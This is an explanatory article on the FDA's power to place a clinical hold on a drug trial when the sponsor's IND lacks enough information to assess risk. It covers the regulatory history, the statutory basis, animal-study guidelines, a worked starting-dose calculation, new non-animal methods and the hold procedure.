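# Insufficient Information to Assess Risk as a Ground for FDA Clinical Holds

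## What a clinical hold is, and the two findings that can justify one

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one already under way. FDA can issue a hold if it finds the trial too dangerous for participants, or if the trial's organiser has not supplied enough data for the agency to judge the danger. In the second case, FDA need not show that the drug would harm anyone. FDA wrote both grounds into its regulations in 1987, and Congress wrote the power to order holds into the statute in 1997.

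### How a drug trial begins

The opening subsection of *21 U.S.C. § 355*, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approval in effect. Taken alone, this would make approval impossible, because a company needs human trials to win approval and has to ship the unapproved drug to doctors to run them. The law therefore exempts drugs under investigation, on conditions that FDA sets.

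To claim the exemption, a sponsor files an investigational new drug application, or IND. The sponsor is the company, institution or person who takes responsibility for the trial. The IND is a file on the drug and the planned trial that includes animal results, manufacturing data and the trial protocol. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the government's online text as it stood in June 2026, allows a sponsor whose IND is in effect to ship the drug for use in trials. IND once stood for "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug", which better describes its legal effect.

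Drug developers generally test a new drug in people in three phases, which may overlap. In Phase 1, the first use in humans, investigators usually give the drug to 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers and watch how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase 2, they run controlled studies in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred, to see whether the drug works and to find its common short-term risks. Phase 3 trials enrol several hundred to several thousand people and provide the evidence for weighing the drug's overall benefits and risks.

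An IND goes into effect 30 days after FDA receives it, unless FDA notifies the sponsor of a hold or clears the trial sooner. If FDA doesn't respond, the sponsor may begin dosing after the 30 days without written approval. In *Proposed New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1983), FDA considered requiring sponsors to wait for written permission but decided against it. It thought the existing arrangement had worked well and reported that research could proceed within 30 days in 90 percent of cases. Trials that enrol people without their informed consent under 21 CFR 50.24 are a narrow exception and cannot start without FDA's written authorisation.

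The 30-day default applies even when an IND is missing data. FDA may write to a sponsor at any time to point out gaps in the IND or ask for more information, but such a letter is only advice unless a hold order comes with it. A sponsor can therefore receive a request for more animal data, decline it and start the trial on schedule. In 1983 FDA noted that some sponsors had been reading these letters as binding, and it proposed the present wording partly to correct that misreading. FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000), a guidance document, describes only two outcomes for an IND, which either proceeds or goes on hold, in whole or in part. If reviewers cannot tell whether a trial is safe and do not impose a hold, the sponsor may start it once the 30 days have passed.

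### The grounds for holding a Phase 1 trial

The regulation on holds, 21 CFR 312.42, gives FDA five grounds for stopping a Phase 1 trial:

1. The trial puts its participants, or would put them, at "unreasonable and significant risk" of becoming ill or being injured.
2. The investigators named in the IND lack the training and experience to run the trial.
3. The investigator brochure, the document that informs the trial's doctors about the drug, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
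4. The IND lacks "sufficient information required under § 312.23 to assess the risks to subjects".
5. The trial concerns a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and it excludes men or women who could have children because of a possible risk to reproduction or to offspring.

FDA added the fifth ground in June 2000 with *Clinical hold for products intended for life threatening conditions* (2000). The other four date from the 1980s. The first (unreasonable risk) and the fourth (insufficient information) both concern physical danger to participants, but they require different findings.

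Under the unreasonable-risk ground, FDA concludes that the drug, at the dose being tested, poses a danger that the trial's participants should not have to face. The insufficient-information ground applies when the data in the IND do not allow FDA to judge how dangerous the trial is.

FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the agency's public guide to holds, illustrates both findings with impurities, the unwanted substances left over from making a drug. FDA may order a hold because a product's impurity profile is "indicative of a potential health hazard" or because the profile is "insufficiently defined to assess health hazard". In the first case chemists know what is in the vial and have reason to fear it, while in the second they do not know its contents well enough to judge the hazard. The sponsor gets the same order either way, and participants may not receive the drug.

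A hold for missing information can be correct when issued even if the drug later proves harmless, because the finding concerned only what the sponsor had submitted. To resolve a finding of unreasonable risk, a sponsor must make the trial safer, for instance by lowering the dose or choosing other patients, or persuade FDA that it misread the evidence. If FDA instead finds that information is insufficient, the sponsor can supply the missing study or limit the trial to what the existing data cover.

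The unreasonable-risk ground also involves weighing risk against benefit. A risk that would be unreasonable for a healthy volunteer may be reasonable for a dying patient who has no other treatment. In 1983, FDA described the risk in question as one "without commensurate benefit to the subject". The text of the insufficient-information ground does not include this balancing. It still allows some flexibility, because the amount of information FDA expects varies with the novelty of the drug, its known or suspected risks and the phase of testing.

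An old handbook from the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER), the part of FDA that reviews most drugs, combines the two findings in one sentence. CDER's *Clinical Hold Decision* says the Center uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that the study can go ahead without unreasonable risk. On this account there is a single standard, reasonable risk, and a sponsor can fall short of it in two ways. Reviewers may conclude from the evidence that the trial doesn't meet the standard, or they may have too little evidence to tell. This puts the burden of persuasion on the sponsor, rather than requiring FDA to prove harm before it can act. The handbook is only a summary, though, and the regulation states the two findings separately.

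The two findings can still overlap. When FDA finished rewriting the IND rules in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), it noted that poor manufacturing controls were listed as a reason to terminate an IND but not as a reason for a hold. FDA explained that it could still hold a trial over poor controls if they posed an unreasonable risk. Poor controls often mean that nobody can be sure what each dose contains, so FDA was willing, at least in some cases, to treat uncertainty about the product as a risk in itself.

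### Later phases, and termination

Under 312.42(b)(2)(i), FDA may hold a proposed or ongoing Phase 2 or Phase 3 trial for any of the reasons that apply to Phase 1, including insufficient information to assess risk. The data must always support the particular study, so data that were ample for a few days of dosing in 30 volunteers may be insufficient for a year of dosing in patients. In December 2018, FDA placed a partial hold on long-term human testing of Vanda Pharmaceuticals' drug tradipitant because it concluded that it "could not properly assess the risks" of long-term use, as federal judge John Bates recounted in his *Memorandum Opinion* on the company's lawsuit.

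FDA may also stop a Phase 2 or 3 trial if its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". In the 1980s, several commenters objected that FDA should not halt trials over scientific quality alone. FDA replied that the wording put a substantial burden on the agency to show that a defect was critical. The insufficient-information ground has no word comparable to "clearly", so on the text alone, FDA must meet a higher standard to stop a badly designed late trial than to stop one whose risks it cannot assess.

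Missing information can also lead FDA to terminate an IND. Unlike a hold, termination requires the sponsor to end every trial under the IND and dispose of the unused drug. Under eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination*, FDA may propose termination in Phase 1 if the IND lacks sufficient information "to assess the safety to subjects of the clinical investigations". This ground is nearly identical to the hold provision and, like it, also applies in Phases 2 and 3.

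Termination also requires more procedure than a hold. FDA must ordinarily propose the termination first and give the sponsor 30 days to correct the problem or explain itself. If FDA rejects the explanation, the sponsor can request a regulatory hearing. FDA can skip these steps only if it finds an immediate and substantial danger to health. In 1983, FDA described the hold as a temporary measure and termination as a step for cases where the research had no real prospect of continuing, and said it had rarely used termination. Sponsors can usually fill a gap in the data, so a hold is the natural response to one.

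### From unwritten practice to statute

Before 1962 the law had few rules on experimental drugs. According to the House committee that reported on that year's legislation, the existing exemption required that a drug be labeled for investigational use and go only to qualified experts. Congress tightened the system in the Drug Amendments of 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. FDA had already proposed stricter rules on investigational drugs, which the committee endorsed and FDA issued in January 1963.

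The 1962 law allowed the government to attach "other conditions relating to the protection of the public health" to the exemption, beyond those the statute listed. In its 1987 preamble, FDA relied on this language to defend its rules on the doctors who run trials, arguing that the listed conditions were only examples. The same reasoning would support a rule that a trial may not start until the sponsor has supplied enough information to assess it.

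For two decades FDA ordered holds under regulations that gave it 30 days to review an IND but did not specify which deficiencies would justify a hold or require the agency to explain its decisions. The 1983 proposal was the first to list those deficiencies, and missing information was the fourth item. FDA received about 1,100 INDs a year at the time and expected the new criteria to cut the number of commercial INDs on hold by roughly 30 percent.

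Most of that reduction was to come from narrowing what reviewers looked at. Critics had complained that FDA overregulated early research by reviewing aspects of study design that had no bearing on safety. The 1987 rule limited Phase 1 review to the safety of participants and left scientific quality to the later phases. FDA reasoned that about 80 percent of early investigations never led to a marketing application, so perfecting their design was not worth the effort as long as nobody was at risk. One commenter objected that a badly designed experiment is unsafe by definition because it exposes people to risk for nothing. FDA conceded that some poor studies would go ahead under the narrower review, but it did not expect this to happen often and noted that it would still have checked each study for safety.

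FDA also considered letting sponsors submit their first INDs to private review boards instead of to the agency. Opponents feared that sponsors would shop around for lenient boards. FDA received six comments in favour of the idea and twelve against, and in 1987 it only asked for further views on a pilot scheme.

FDA kept the insufficient-information ground when it rewrote its rules to give sponsors more freedom. It narrowed Phase 1 review to safety but kept the power to stop a trial for lack of safety data. In the highlights of both the proposal and the final rule, FDA described Phase 1 holds as limited to cases of "unreasonable and significant risk", although the rules listed missing information as a separate reason. The drafters may have regarded a risk that nobody can assess as one kind of unreasonable risk, or they may have been abbreviating.

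### Which part of the statute supports the ground

Congress added clinical holds to the statute in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(i)(2), a trial may begin 30 days after the government receives a submission with specified contents, including adequate reports of the basic information "necessary to assess the safety of the drug" for use in the trial. Paragraph (3) gives the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who acts through FDA, two alternative grounds for ordering a hold. The Secretary may order one after determining that the drug represents an unreasonable risk to participants' safety, given factors such as the information about the drug, the trial's design and the participants' health. The Secretary may also order a hold for other reasons established by regulation, and the statute expressly includes reasons that FDA had established by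 regulation before the 1997 Act.

Either finding could support a hold for missing information. Under the unreasonable-risk clause, FDA could argue that exposing people to a danger of unknown size is itself unreasonable, and that Congress invited this reading by listing information about the drug among the things to consider. The CDER handbook's phrase "cannot confirm" fits that view. However, this argument reads "risk" very broadly, and a sponsor could fairly reply that FDA has identified only missing documentation, not a risk.

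The clause on other reasons is the firmer basis for an insufficient-information hold, because that ground was established by regulation and had been in force for ten years when Congress passed the Act. Under this clause, FDA does not have to argue that missing information is itself a danger. It does need a regulation, which it must ordinarily open to public comment before adopting, so it cannot invent a new kind of reason during a dispute with one sponsor. Paragraph (2) also supports these holds. If the right to start after 30 days depends on submitting enough information to assess safety, a sponsor that has not done so has a weak claim to that right.

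Vanda (2019) took the opposite position in its complaint over tradipitant. It contended that the statute authorises a hold only where FDA demonstrates an "unreasonable risk to the safety of the persons" in the trial, and that initial studies of tradipitant in animals and humans had shown no safety signal of concern for humans. Vanda lost, and its reading would also leave the clause on other reasons with no function and remove the insufficient-information ground that Congress had kept in 1997.

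## What information counts as enough

The insufficient-information ground cites section 312.23, which lists what an IND must contain. The headings are fixed, but the amount of evidence needed under each depends on the trial. FDA and foreign regulators have provided much of the detail in guidance, some of it numerical.

### What goes into the file

Section 312.23 (eCFR) starts by requiring a cover sheet and ends by requiring any other information FDA needs. Most of the evidence about risk falls under five of its parts.

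The protocol is the trial plan, which specifies who will take the drug, how much, for how long, and how doctors will watch for harm. A Phase 1 protocol can be an outline. The sponsor must estimate the number of participants, describe the safety exclusions and set out the dosing plan, but needs to give full detail only on matters critical to safety, such as monitoring vital signs and blood chemistry. The other parts of the submission must support the exposure that the protocol sets.

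The investigator brochure summarises the drug's effects in animals and people, and describes the side effects to expect and the precautions to take. It should contain enough information for a doctor to recognise an injury from the drug and know how to respond.

In the section on chemistry, manufacturing and control, the sponsor describes the drug substance, names its manufacturer and gives the limits and test methods that assure its identity, strength, quality and purity. The sponsor must also show that the substance stays stable during the animal studies and the trial. FDA does not expect final specifications until the end of development, and a very short trial needs only limited stability data.

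The pharmacology and toxicology section covers what the drug does to the body, which organs it damages and at what dose. The sponsor must supply "adequate information" from the studies in laboratory animals or in vitro (in cells or tissue outside the body) that led it to conclude that the trial is reasonably safe. It must also identify the people who reached that conclusion and give their qualifications. For each toxicology study that mainly supports the trial's safety, it must submit the full data in tables so that FDA's reviewers can check the conclusion.

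The last of the five parts is previous human experience. If people have already taken the drug, in a trial or as a marketed product, the sponsor must report any information relevant to safety and name any country where the drug was withdrawn for reasons potentially related to safety. A drug new to humans has no such record, so the assessment of its safety relies entirely on laboratory and animal data.

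The rule on toxicology comes closest to defining "enough". Under it, the "kind, duration, and scope of animal and other tests required" depend on "the duration and nature of the proposed clinical investigations".

Two provisions allow the required information to vary from the list. Under paragraph (a)(11), the sponsor must submit any other relevant information that FDA requests and needs for its review. On a plain reading, the information "required under § 312.23" therefore includes whatever FDA specifically requests under that paragraph, so a sponsor cannot be sure that completing every heading will be enough. Section 312.10, also in eCFR, allows a sponsor to request a waiver of a requirement. FDA may grant the waiver if the omission would not pose a significant and unreasonable risk to participants and a further condition is met, for instance that the sponsor's alternative satisfies the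 requirement or that FDA doesn't need the item to evaluate the application.

### How guidance puts numbers on "adequate"

Section 312.23 does not specify how many weeks of animal data a sponsor needs for a month of human dosing. The usual answer comes from M3(R2), a guideline that regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug-testing standards across regions. The American edition is FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010). "Nonclinical" means testing without human participants.

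The principle is that animals should receive the drug for at least as long as people will, up to a ceiling. Sponsors should test two mammalian species, at least one of them not a rodent. The recommended minimum lengths for these repeated-dose studies are:

| Longest dosing in the human trial | Rodent study | Nonrodent study |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 weeks to 6 months | Same length as the trial | Same length as the trial |
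| More than 6 months | 6 months | 9 months |

A seven-month trial and a five-year trial require animal studies of the same length. The nine-month figure for nonrodents came from a comparison of six-month and twelve-month studies. According to *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals*, an ICH guideline published by Japan's drug regulator, PMDA, some drugs had produced findings by twelve months that had not appeared by six. Regulators concluded that a nine-month study would or could have detected them, but disagreed on how much the findings mattered for patients. The EU accepts six-month studies in nonrodents.

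M3(R2) also contains several exceptions. A sponsor can sometimes start a trial longer than three months with three-month animal studies, as long as it supplies the complete long-term data before any participant has been dosed for more than three months. In the United States, nonrodent studies of up to six months can be appropriate for drugs taken intermittently, such as migraine treatments, and for diseases with short life expectancy. If a drug has already shown significant therapeutic gain, regulators may let a trial run longer than the animal studies.

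Under the guideline, sponsors should also generally test the drug's effects on the heart and circulation, the central nervous system and breathing before first human exposure. One test for gene mutations is usually enough to support a single-dose trial. Repeated-dose trials also require a test for chromosome damage in mammalian cells or animals, and the full set of genetic toxicity tests should be complete before Phase 2.

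The recommended studies also depend on whether they will support a trial or marketing. Two-week studies are enough to support a two-week trial, but to market a drug that patients will take for up to two weeks, a sponsor should run one-month studies in both species. FDA's reason is that more people will take a marketed drug, and under less control than in a trial.

None of these numbers is binding. The cover note to M3(R2) describes the document as FDA's current thinking, which does not bind the agency or the public, and allows any alternative that satisfies the statute and regulations. *An FDA/CDER perspective on nonclinical testing strategies* (2020) also acknowledges that there is "no exact number and type" of required studies. A sponsor that ends a dog study at eight months instead of nine has therefore not broken a rule, but it must still show that its information is adequate, and reviewers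 will want a reason for the difference. Sponsors sometimes refuse to run the longer study, as Vanda did with a nine-month dog study of tradipitant.

### Working out a first dose

Before a drug's first human trial, the sponsor must also choose a starting dose. FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005), another nonbinding document, describes the standard method for healthy adults. The method begins with the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Of the doses that researchers gave to a species, this is the largest at which the treated animals did not have significantly more adverse effects than an untreated control group. An effect that matters biologically counts as adverse even if it is not statistically significant.

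Suppose that a sponsor has studied its drug in rats and dogs. The calculation runs as follows.

1. Find the NOAEL in each species. In this example it is 50 mg per kg of body weight in rats and 10 mg/kg in dogs.
2. Convert each NOAEL to a human-equivalent dose. Small animals usually tolerate more drug per kilogram than large ones, and toxic doses line up better across species when researchers scale them to body surface area. For a 60 kg person, FDA's standard divisors are 6.2 for rats and 1.8 for dogs. The rat figure becomes 50 ÷ 6.2, or about 8.1 mg/kg, and the dog figure becomes 10 ÷ 1.8, or about 5.6 mg/kg.
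3. Choose the most appropriate species. Unless there is evidence that one species is the better guide to humans, FDA's default is the most sensitive one, meaning the one with the lowest human-equivalent dose. Here that is the dog.
4. Divide by a safety factor, normally 10. This gives about 0.56 mg/kg.
5. Multiply by 60 kg. The maximum recommended starting dose is about 33 mg.

FDA also suggests comparing the result with the dose at which the drug begins to have its intended effect, and starting lower if that dose is smaller.

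The safety factor allows for the ways animal studies can understate the risk to people. People may be more sensitive to the drug than the animals were, absorb it or break it down differently, or suffer harms that are hard to detect in animals, such as headaches or mental disturbances. The factor of 10 is a convention, which FDA calls "a historically accepted value". Evaluators should consider a larger factor if the animal injuries were severe or irreversible, if they came without warning signs, if the drug acts on a target untested in people, or if the study used too few dose levels to show how harm rises with dose. With a factor of 20, the starting dose in the example falls to about 17 mg. A lower dose can therefore offset some uncertainty without a new study.

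Without the dog study, step 3 is impossible because there is no second species to compare with the rat. The sponsor can still calculate a dose from the rat data alone, 8.1 ÷ 10 × 60, or about 48 mg. This apparently safe dose is 45 percent larger than before, though it rests on less evidence. The missing study might have shown a NOAEL of only 1 mg/kg in dogs. The human equivalent would then be 0.56 mg/kg, or 33 mg for a 60 kg person, before any safety factor. A first dose of 48 mg would exceed the human equivalent of the highest dose that dogs had tolerated, and the sponsor could not have known this from the rat data.

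Information can also be insufficient when the sponsor runs both studies but every dose harms the dogs, including the lowest, 10 mg/kg. The calculation then stops at step 1 because the study has not found a NOAEL for dogs. The sponsor knows that 10 mg/kg is harmful but not how much lower a harmless dose would be. The method would give a first human dose of 30 mg if the dogs' true NOAEL were 9 mg/kg, but only 0.33 mg if it were 0.1 mg/kg. FDA does not generally use the lowest harmful dose as a benchmark for healthy volunteers, and a sponsor that proposed a larger safety factor to compensate would be guessing how large to make it. Using the rat NOAEL would be worse, because it converts to 8.1 mg/kg in humans, while the 10 mg/kg that harmed the dogs converts to only 5.6 mg/kg. The sponsor needs another dog study at lower doses.

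The sponsor could also propose a much smaller trial. FDA describes smaller sets of supporting studies for exploratory trials, which expose a few people briefly and have no therapeutic purpose. With the smallest set, each participant can receive no more than 100 micrograms in total. That total also can't exceed 1/100 of the NOAEL, scaled for body size, or 1/100 of the dose at which the drug starts to act. A single-dose toxicity study in one species, usually a rodent, can support such a trial, and no tests for genetic damage are necessary. A sponsor with suitable rat data but no dog study could therefore learn how the drug moves through the human body, using about 1/330 of the 33 mg dose in the example.

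### When a clean study leaves the risk unknown

Regulators are cautious about animal studies in which no dose caused harm. The NOAEL in such a study is simply the highest dose the sponsor chose to test, and doctors still don't know which organ the drug would damage first or what to monitor. M3(R2) therefore asks sponsors to raise the dose, for example to the highest the animals can tolerate, to a general limit of 1,000 mg/kg per day, or to about 50 times the expected human exposure. If the sponsor relies on the 50-fold margin, FDA generally wants the studies to have found a dose-limiting toxicity in at least one species before Phase 3.

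A study can also be too short. The drugs whose effects appeared by twelve months but not by six would have seemed safe in a six-month study. A six-month study with no findings supports six months of dosing but does not show whether longer dosing is safe.

Studies with small groups can miss harms that are not rare. The single-dose studies that support many exploratory trials usually use groups of ten rodents or three nonrodents of each sex. If a dose injures one animal in ten, the chance of seeing no injury is 53 percent in a group of six dogs (0.9⁶) and 12 percent in a group of 20 rats. If it injures one in a hundred, the chance for six dogs rises to 94 percent. High doses partly compensate because they tend to make injuries more frequent, but they do little to reveal a reaction that depends more on an individual's susceptibility than on dose.

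An animal study may have used the wrong species. FDA gives the example of phosphorothioate antisense drugs, short strands of modified genetic material that can activate complement, a part of the immune system. Monkeys have the same dose-limiting reaction as people but rodents do not, so a rat study could miss the main danger. Many antibodies and other biological drugs bind only to human proteins or close relatives of them. If a drug doesn't bind to anything in the test animal, the study is unlikely to show the harm that binding causes. People may also break a drug down into a product that the test animals barely made. If that product accounts for more than a tenth of the drug-related exposure in people, and people have significantly more of it than the animals did, FDA recommends separate safety studies of it in time for Phase 3.

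Whether the information is enough also depends on the batch. Sponsors often change how they make a drug between the animal studies and the trial, and FDA expects such changes as production grows. A new process can leave a different impurity in the vial. The animal study is then still accurate for the material it tested, but participants will receive something slightly different. This is why section 312.23 requires evidence on identity, purity and stability alongside the toxicology, and why FDA's examples of reasons for a hold include a product that cannot stay chemically stable throughout the testing programme.

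FDA's other examples include animal data that do not support the planned dose, route or duration. They also include poor-quality toxicology studies that did not follow good laboratory practice, the federal standards for running and recording safety studies. The results of these studies are hard to interpret, and the sponsor has not followed up on a safety signal. In both cases the sponsor has done some testing, but FDA can impose a hold because the tests leave questions about risk unanswered.

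### What sponsors may submit instead of animal studies

FDA's regulations have long allowed non-animal evidence. Section 312.23 mentions in vitro studies, and in slides for the National Academies in August 2022 the agency stated that its legal framework does not dictate the type or design of the studies that support a trial. It said the limit was scientific, because for some questions no valid non-animal method existed. Congress passed the FDA Modernization Act 2.0 in December 2022. RAPS's *FDA drafts guidance on animal testing alternatives* explains that the act confirmed that sponsors can support an IND with non-animal methods in place of animal studies.

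In April 2025 FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing by using new approach methodologies (NAMs). These include tests on human cells, organoids (small lumps of tissue grown from cells), organs-on-chips (devices that hold living cells in organ-like conditions) and computer models. In October 2025, according to Spencer Fane's *FDA reports meeting year one goals for reducing animal drug testing*, the agency published a list of cases in which it is open to a reduced testing programme, which can mean fewer animals or fewer species as well as NAMs. A December 2025 draft proposed fewer monkey studies for monoclonal antibodies, which are drugs made from a single type of antibody.

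Three steps followed in 2026. The draft guidance that FDA issued in March sets out four things for a sponsor to establish about a NAM:

- the specific regulatory decision it is meant to inform
- its relevance to human biology
- its reliability and reproducibility
- its fitness for that decision

An FDA official told reporters that "neither validation nor qualification is necessary" for a new approach methodology (NAM) to support a drug application, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA, NIH pledge more flexibility and $150M investment for animal testing alternatives*. Officials on the same call expected some animal testing to continue and had no plans to offer faster reviews to sponsors who try new methods.

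For certain cancer drugs, FDA (2026) went further in a second draft, open for comment until 30 July. Depending on the case, the agency would accept one relevant species instead of two, rodent studies alone, or a written assessment of all the available evidence instead of a three-month monkey study. If a drug does not bind to its target in any animal, animal testing may be unnecessary, for the same reason that a clean result in an unsuitable species is uninformative.

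The third step changes the wording of the regulations. On 21 September 2026, FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" and "animal studies" with "nonclinical tests" and "nonclinical studies", and defines the new terms in line with the 2022 law. Congress had been considering a bill that would order a similar change. The Senate passed its version in December 2025 (Buntz, 2025, *Senate clears FDA Modernization Act 3.0*), and the House text gave FDA a year from enactment to act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). FDA's rule is due to take effect on 4 February 2027, according to National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026), unless significant adverse comments lead the agency to withdraw it. In that case, FDA will continue with ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking.

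FDA has stated that the rule does not change evidentiary standards, so the insufficient-information ground still applies. Sponsors have more ways to meet those standards, but they may now have to convince a reviewer that a method is sound before its results count. A new liver chip, for example, may need much more justification than a two-week rat study.

FDA's main argument for the change is that animals predict human responses poorly. It cites a figure that over 90 percent of drugs that appear safe in animals are never approved. That figure includes drugs that failed because they didn't work, so it overstates how often animal studies miss a danger. FDA still sees a role for animal studies where harm arises from interactions between organs, which a device containing one tissue may not reproduce.

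The new methods are also hard to use in the starting-dose calculation. A test on cells shows the concentration at which a drug does damage, but it does not yield the NOAEL in mg/kg that step 1 requires. The sponsor therefore needs a way to convert a concentration to a dose, which computer models of how the body absorbs and clears a drug can provide. In 2005 FDA estimated that most INDs lacked the detailed animal data to build such a model reliably, but that estimate predates most of the current tools.

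International practice may also slow the shift. RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reported in June 2026 that experts thought the plan had already made an impact, but they named scaling and international harmonisation as challenges. M3(R2) is a shared standard, and a sponsor that wants to run trials in Europe and Japan as well as the United States may keep testing in two species because regulators elsewhere still expect it.

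## How a gap in the data becomes a hold, and how the hold ends

A gap in an IND stops a new trial only if FDA orders a hold within the 30-day review. Suppose a sponsor plans a Phase 1 trial in which healthy volunteers will take a new drug daily for 28 days. The sponsor has a 28-day rat study but only a 14-day dog study. Under the M3(R2) guideline, the dog data support only 14 of the 28 days of dosing. FDA receives the IND on 1 June, so it has until 1 July to order a hold.

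### The first 30 days

FDA first confirms the date of receipt to the sponsor in writing. A project manager then coordinates the review team. Chemists check what is in the capsules and whether it stays stable, toxicologists compare the animal studies with the planned dose and duration, and physicians review the protocol and the safety monitoring. Under FDA's *Good Review Practice* (2013), reviewers in CDER give the closest scrutiny to whatever affects participants' safety. In this example, the toxicologist could notice the short dog study in the first week, because the summary of the animal studies gives its length. Other gaps, such as a flaw in how a laboratory ran a study, may appear only when a reviewer works through the full data.

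If FDA finds a deficiency that could justify a hold, section 312.42(c) requires it to try to resolve the deficiency with the sponsor before issuing the order, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the procedure that CDER staff follow, requires a manager at team-leader level or above to take part in the discussion. FDA's other drug-reviewing center, the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER), handles vaccines, gene therapies and similar products. FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023) sets CBER staff a target of requesting missing information by day 21, as resources allow. For an IND received on 1 June, that is 22 June, which leaves nine days for the sponsor to answer and for reviewers to read the answer.

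In nine days the sponsor can send a report it already has, but it cannot run a new dog study. The quickest solution in the example is to cut the trial to 14 days of dosing. According to FDA's *IND Process and Review Procedures (Including Clinical Holds)* (1998), an earlier version of the CDER procedure, this is not a hold if the sponsor agrees to the shorter trial and FDA attaches no condition to later studies. It is a partial hold if volunteers may take the drug for 14 days but nobody may go on to day 28 until FDA has reviewed a longer dog study and given permission.

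In its guidance on complete responses, FDA reports that discussion can resolve most potential holds, "particularly those based on inadequate patient monitoring", but it gives no figures. A sponsor can fix inadequate monitoring by adding blood tests to the protocol, so this experience is weak evidence of how often discussion resolves a potential hold over a missing animal study.

If the problem remains, each reviewer who favours a hold records the reasons and the information that would correct the deficiency. The reviewer's team leader signs the review or, if they disagree, files a separate one explaining why. CDER expects these reviews by day 30, but a reviewer who runs out of time may file a memo describing the deficiencies and finish the full review by day 60, so the hold order can come before the full review.

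The division director makes the final decision and cannot delegate it to anyone more junior. If FDA notifies a company by telephone, the director joins the call and discusses the reasons. For a trial run by an academic investigator, the project manager may call instead. FDA can also send the order by fax or secure email, but it must reach the sponsor by 1 July.

If FDA places a hold on a trial before it starts, the trial's doctors may not give anyone the drug. If the trial is already under way, they must stop enrolling, and existing patients should come off the drug unless FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, advice for small companies from the National Institutes of Health, recommends asking FDA at once whether the hold is full or partial and whether enrolled patients can keep taking the drug.

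### Which gaps justify a hold

Every early IND lacks data that the sponsor will need to market the drug, so reviewers have to decide which gaps prevent them from judging the safety of the proposed trial. The 1998 procedure called it a waste of resources to send sponsors long lists of "NDA-type" deficiencies, meaning items needed for a new drug application, the later request to sell the drug. Reviewers were to ask whether they needed each item to determine the safety of the proposed trial.

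Whether a study raises a hold issue therefore depends on the trial the sponsor proposes. In the example, the 14-day dog study is too short for a 28-day trial, so it raises a hold issue. If the sponsor had proposed 14 days of dosing and mentioned a 28-day trial for the following year, the reviewer could only have commented that the later trial would need a longer dog study, and the sponsor could have started the first trial on schedule.

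The 1998 procedure also ordinarily barred reviewers from asking for Phase 1 information beyond what FDA's published guidance listed. A reviewer who thought more was necessary had to consult the team leader and then the division director, and make clear to the sponsor in the request that both had been consulted. The 2018 revision omitted the general review procedures, as FDAnews' *FDA Consolidates, Focuses MAPP Document on IND Clinical Holds* reported. It kept a single sentence, under which reviewers generally should not raise marketing-type deficiencies at this stage. Under the 2013 review principles, staff should still distinguish hold issues and other critical deficiencies from optional comments.

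Sponsors do not always know how much data FDA requires. In 2026 FDA acknowledged that some companies had been submitting more data than early trials needed, and it launched a webpage to explain which manufacturing data a Phase 1 IND must include and which can wait. In June the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that Congress created to support FDA's work, recommended that the agency clarify "required" versus "presumed-required" IND data. The extra submissions are an understandable precaution, since FDA can stop a trial if the sponsor submits too little.

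### The hold letter and the sponsor's answer

After the call, the division director must send a written explanation as soon as possible and within 30 days (by 31 July in the example). FDA proposed 15 days in 1983 but decided that this might be too short for a complete explanation. CDER gave its staff seven days in its 1998 procedure, then returned to 30 in the 2018 version. A sponsor can therefore have only the telephone call to work from for a month. The call may be enough to start planning a dog study, but the sponsor would be unwise to begin the study before it knows which doses and measurements FDA wants.

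The letter gives the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor must take. In the example, FDA would list the 14-day dog study as the deficiency and ask for either a dog study of at least 28 days or a shorter trial. FDA may add unrelated comments if it marks them as non-hold issues. Under the 1998 procedure, staff also assigned each hold a category, such as H2 for pharmacology and toxicology, H3 for chemistry or H7 for dose and duration. The categories showed the subject of the problem but not the legal ground, so an H2 hold could mean either that the drug had injured dogs or that the sponsor had not tested it in dogs.

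Sometimes FDA cannot give the sponsor the full explanation for a hold. A supplier may file confidential manufacturing details with FDA in a master file, which the sponsor's IND cites although the sponsor has not read it. *CBER updates two guides for staff on reviewing INDs* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that CBER revised its hold procedure in January 2026 to cover deficient master files. FDA tells the sponsor that the file is insufficient and may name the general subject of the problem, but it gives the details only to the supplier. The sponsor then has to persuade the supplier to fix the problem without knowing exactly what it is.

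The sponsor answers the letter with a complete response. CDER defines this as a response that addresses every deficiency in the letter, whether or not it resolves them. Three possible answers from the sponsor in the example show the difference:

- It sends the results of a new 28-day dog study. This is a complete response, and it will probably resolve the issue if the results are clean.
- It argues in detail that the existing rat and dog data are adequate. This probably counts as complete, because it addresses the deficiency, but FDA may reject the argument.
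- It sends a plan for the dog study and promises the results in the autumn. This is only a partial response and does not start FDA's clock.

CBER defines a complete response as one adequate for deciding whether to lift or continue the hold, a standard that may be harder to meet with argument alone. If a sponsor calls its response complete and the center disagrees, CDER must tell the sponsor within 14 days, while CBER allows itself up to 30. A sponsor whose response to CBER is missing one item could lose a month before learning that no review had begun.

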